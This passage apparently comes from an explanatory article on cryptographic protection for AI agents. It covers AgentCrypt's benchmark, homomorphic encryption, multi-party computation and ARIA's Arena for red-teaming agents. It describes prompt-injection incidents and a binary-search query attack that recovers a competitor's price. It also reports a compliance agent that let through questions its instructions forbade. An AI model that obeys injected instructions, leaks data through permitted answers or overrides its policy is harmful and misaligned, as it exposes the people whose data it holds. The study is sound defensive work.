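- The pre-approved tools work correctly, and their output policies are sensible.
- The key centre gives keys only to people entitled to them, and the system identifies the recipient correctly.

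To test what happens when tags are missing, Karthikeyan and colleagues removed them from cells in ten databases and sent 120 queries for those cells. AgentCrypt stopped every time without returning any data, whereas Microsoft's release of FIDES lets unlabelled data through by default. If a tag is wrong, AgentCrypt still enforces it. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest using language models to help write the tags beforehand, which would reintroduce the models' errors at an earlier stage.

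### How often the agents got it right

For the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote scenarios based on four American privacy laws and the European Union's GDPR, and people checked the scenarios. Each one has an invented database, a question, the role of the person asking, and the correct tool and answer. The questions ask for single records or for sums, averages, medians, minimums and maximums. The researchers added attacks from AgentDojo and two real incidents.

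AgentCrypt reports that agents were correct in 84 percent of 914 scenarios and that privacy held in all 914. That total appears to count the same 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type of mistake. If so, there were 482 different scenarios, of which 338 were attacks or difficult multi-step tasks.

In the ordinary scenarios, agents chose the wrong database 5.5 percent of the time, the wrong rows or columns 1.4 percent, and the wrong tool 4.0 percent. Another 3.5 percent of the scenarios failed because of timeouts and similar errors. These total 14.4 percent, so agents handled at least 85.6 percent of them correctly. Many of the mistakes came from similar names, such as a column called "Balance" in both a loan database and an account database.

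In the other 338 scenarios, the average was only 63 percent. The table shows how much it varied.

| Type of scenario | Number | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional question, like Alice's | 40 | 100 |
| Request in another user's name | 74 | 98.6 |
| Two records with similar names | 48 | 51.2 |
| Data sent to the wrong agent in a chain | 36 | 48.2 |
| Private details slipping into a conversation | 34 | 10 |
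| Attacks from real incidents | 12 | 0 |

As in the FIDES tests, the perfect security score shows only that the design works when the tags are right.

One of the two real incidents was an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI that worked like EchoLeak. The other used a malicious GitHub issue. AgentCrypt kept the data secret both times, but the agents never completed the task correctly. In the Superhuman case, the wrapper's limits on outgoing web requests matter at least as much as the encryption.

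The low score for conversations points to a deeper problem. In one scenario, two assistants try to arrange a meeting, and one says its principal is busy because of an appointment with Dr. Smith. The wrapper can hide that sentence from the other assistant, but the two can't agree on a date if they can't read each other's messages.

### Calculating without decrypting

Fully homomorphic encryption, the optional part of level 3, lets software calculate with data that it can't read. A toy scheme shows the principle. It encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. Someone who has only the ciphertexts can multiply them to get 8 × 27 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. The key holder decrypts this by raising 18 to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 6, which is 2 × 3.

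The toy scheme is easy to break and can only multiply. A fully homomorphic scheme can also add, and software can build any calculation from these two operations. For a message *m* and a function *f*,

Decrypt(*sk*, Eval(*evk*, Encrypt(*pk*, *m*), *f*)) = *f*(*m*).

Here *pk* is the public key, *sk* is the secret key, and *evk* is an extra key that allows calculation but not decryption. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, and Gentry constructed the first such scheme in 2009.

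Alder could keep its leak counts encrypted in the database, and its agent could have a tool add them up without decrypting them. The total would still be encrypted under the database's key. Key switching can convert it into a ciphertext that Birch's key can decrypt, without revealing the number. Fixed code has to choose whose key to use, because a model could be tricked into choosing the attacker's.

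Adding encrypted numbers takes fairly little computation, but comparing them takes a lot because software has to imitate each comparison with a long chain of multiplications. Karthikeyan and colleagues set up their scheme to allow up to 30 multiplications in a row for comparisons and only one for sums. Sorting 50 encrypted values took about 150 seconds on a cloud server with four virtual processors. The method compares every value with every other, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A different scheme, TFHE, was about ten times slower on 64 values.

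Running a language model this way would be far harder, because each token takes billions of multiplications, plus other operations that, like comparisons, are awkward to do on encrypted data. At the 100- to 10,000-fold overhead that Forough and colleagues give, a two-second reply would take between about three minutes and five and a half hours. For now, agents can use tools to calculate with encrypted numbers, but their language models need readable text.

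### Calculating together

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Adding masked numbers is a simple case. Multiplying is harder, but it would let Alder and Birch answer a more useful question, namely how many leaks came from seals made with a new rubber recipe.

For each batch, Alder knows the number of leaks, *x*. Birch knows whether it used the new recipe, *y*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The product *xy* is the number of leaks to count for that batch. The firms again calculate modulo 100. A helper that sees neither firm's data gives Alder two random numbers, *a* and *c*₁, and gives Birch *b* and *c*₂, chosen so that *c*₁ + *c*₂ = *ab*. Then:

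1. Alder sends Birch *d* = *x* − *a*, and Birch sends Alder *e* = *y* − *b*. Because *a* and *b* are random, these numbers reveal nothing about *x* or *y*.
2. Alder computes *c*₁ + *ae*, and Birch computes *c*₂ + *dy*.

The two results add up to *xy*:

*ab* + *a*(*y* − *b*) + (*x* − *a*)*y* = *xy*.

For example, if Birch made a batch with the new recipe and it had three leaks, then *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. If *a* = 12, *b* = 7, *c*₁ = 50 and *c*₂ = 34, Alder sends 91 and Birch sends 94. Alder's result is 78 and Birch's is 25, which add up to 103, or 3 modulo 100. Each result alone looks random. The firms repeat this for every batch with new random numbers, and each adds up its own results. They exchange only those two sums, so they learn the total number of leaks from the new recipe but not the number for any single batch.

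This works only if both firms follow the steps and the helper doesn't collude with either. Each multiplication needs its own random numbers and messages, so running a language model this way would generate enormous traffic.

AgentCrypt borrows its model of the adversary from research on multi-party computation but doesn't include a multi-party computation protocol. Instead, in a test where two agents each held half the rows of a database, a third agent queried both. Agents chose the wrong database in 6.2 percent of the test's scenarios.

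### What an allowed answer gives away

Encryption can't hide what an authorised answer reveals. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a clinical trial participant is allowed to ask for the group's lowest compliance rate but not for anyone's identity. The answer, 63.61, is one person's exact rate, so anyone who already knows who complied least can link it to that person.

Several answers that are harmless on their own can reveal even more together. AgentCrypt is meant to let a company compare its performance with its competitors' without seeing their data. Suppose Cedar's agent is allowed to ask whether Cedar pays Birch more for a seal than Alder does, and Alder's price is between 1 and 1,024 cents. If the agent can enter invented prices for Cedar, it can start in the middle of that range and halve the range with each answer. Ten questions are enough to find Alder's exact price, even though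 every answer complies with the policy.

Alder could require Cedar's price to come from a signed invoice, limit the number of questions, or add noise to the answers. Karthikeyan and colleagues recommend differential privacy but consider its use in conversations an open problem. They cite an attack that succeeded almost half the time against Urania, a system that applies differential privacy to chats.

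Models are also bad at judging which questions to allow. In another test, the researchers put a "compliance agent" between the person asking and the data. The agent let through questions about who ranked highest or lowest, even though its instructions explicitly ruled them out. The paper still counts privacy as intact in these cases because the wrapper protected the data.

### Poison and readable text

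Encrypting data doesn't correct a wrong batch number or remove an injected instruction. It can even make the instruction harder to stop, because a filter along the route can't scan the encrypted text.

A ciphertext doesn't show who created it either. With identity-based encryption, anyone who knows the master public key can encrypt a false message for Birch's quality staff. Homomorphic ciphertexts are even easier to tamper with, because they are designed to let people calculate on data they can't read. An attacker who guesses that a ciphertext contains 4471 can subtract an encrypted 54 to change it to 4417. A signature on the stored ciphertext would expose the change, but every legitimate calculation also produces a new ciphertext that the original signature doesn't cover.

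Some agent also has to read the data. To find out why pumps leak, Alder's model may need the mechanics' notes, which are written in ordinary sentences. At level 3 the model receives them unencrypted, and if it runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives them too. Protected hardware could shield the notes during this step, though it can itself be attacked. Once Birch's agent has decrypted Alder's answer, encryption can't stop Birch from sharing it.

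### ARIA's Arena

Most tests of these defences use attacks that the designers chose. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the UK government, plans to bring in outside attackers. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* sets out a programme of nearly £50 million for agents that coordinate securely without trusting each other. Its centrepiece is the Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. ARIA expects the Arena to open in early 2027. In March, ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) gave a planned launch date of October 2026.

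Each agent will receive a task and a security policy, such as a ban on revealing certain data. Some teams will compete to complete tasks, while red teams will aim only to make other agents break their policies. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets aside an initial £8 million for prizes, including a £1 million grand prize each season.

ARIA plans to score usefulness and security separately because an agent that never communicates leaks nothing but is useless. AgentCrypt had perfect privacy but no correct answers on the two real incidents, which would put it close to that extreme.

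The programme also funds tools for work that AgentCrypt leaves to people. Some would turn a user's vague wishes into a formal security policy. Others would negotiate a policy that both sides accept, then choose or design a cryptographic protocol to enforce it.

One of the funded projects addresses a problem similar to Alder and Birch's. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, wants agents to prove claims about the physical world without revealing confidential records. In CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, a supplier's agent claims that a component meets the specification, and the manufacturer's agent cannot check this. The centre plans to use attestations to tie data to its source, then build proofs from those attestations. Birch could then prove to Alder that its reply matches its production records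 without revealing its recipes, but it could not prove that the records are correct.
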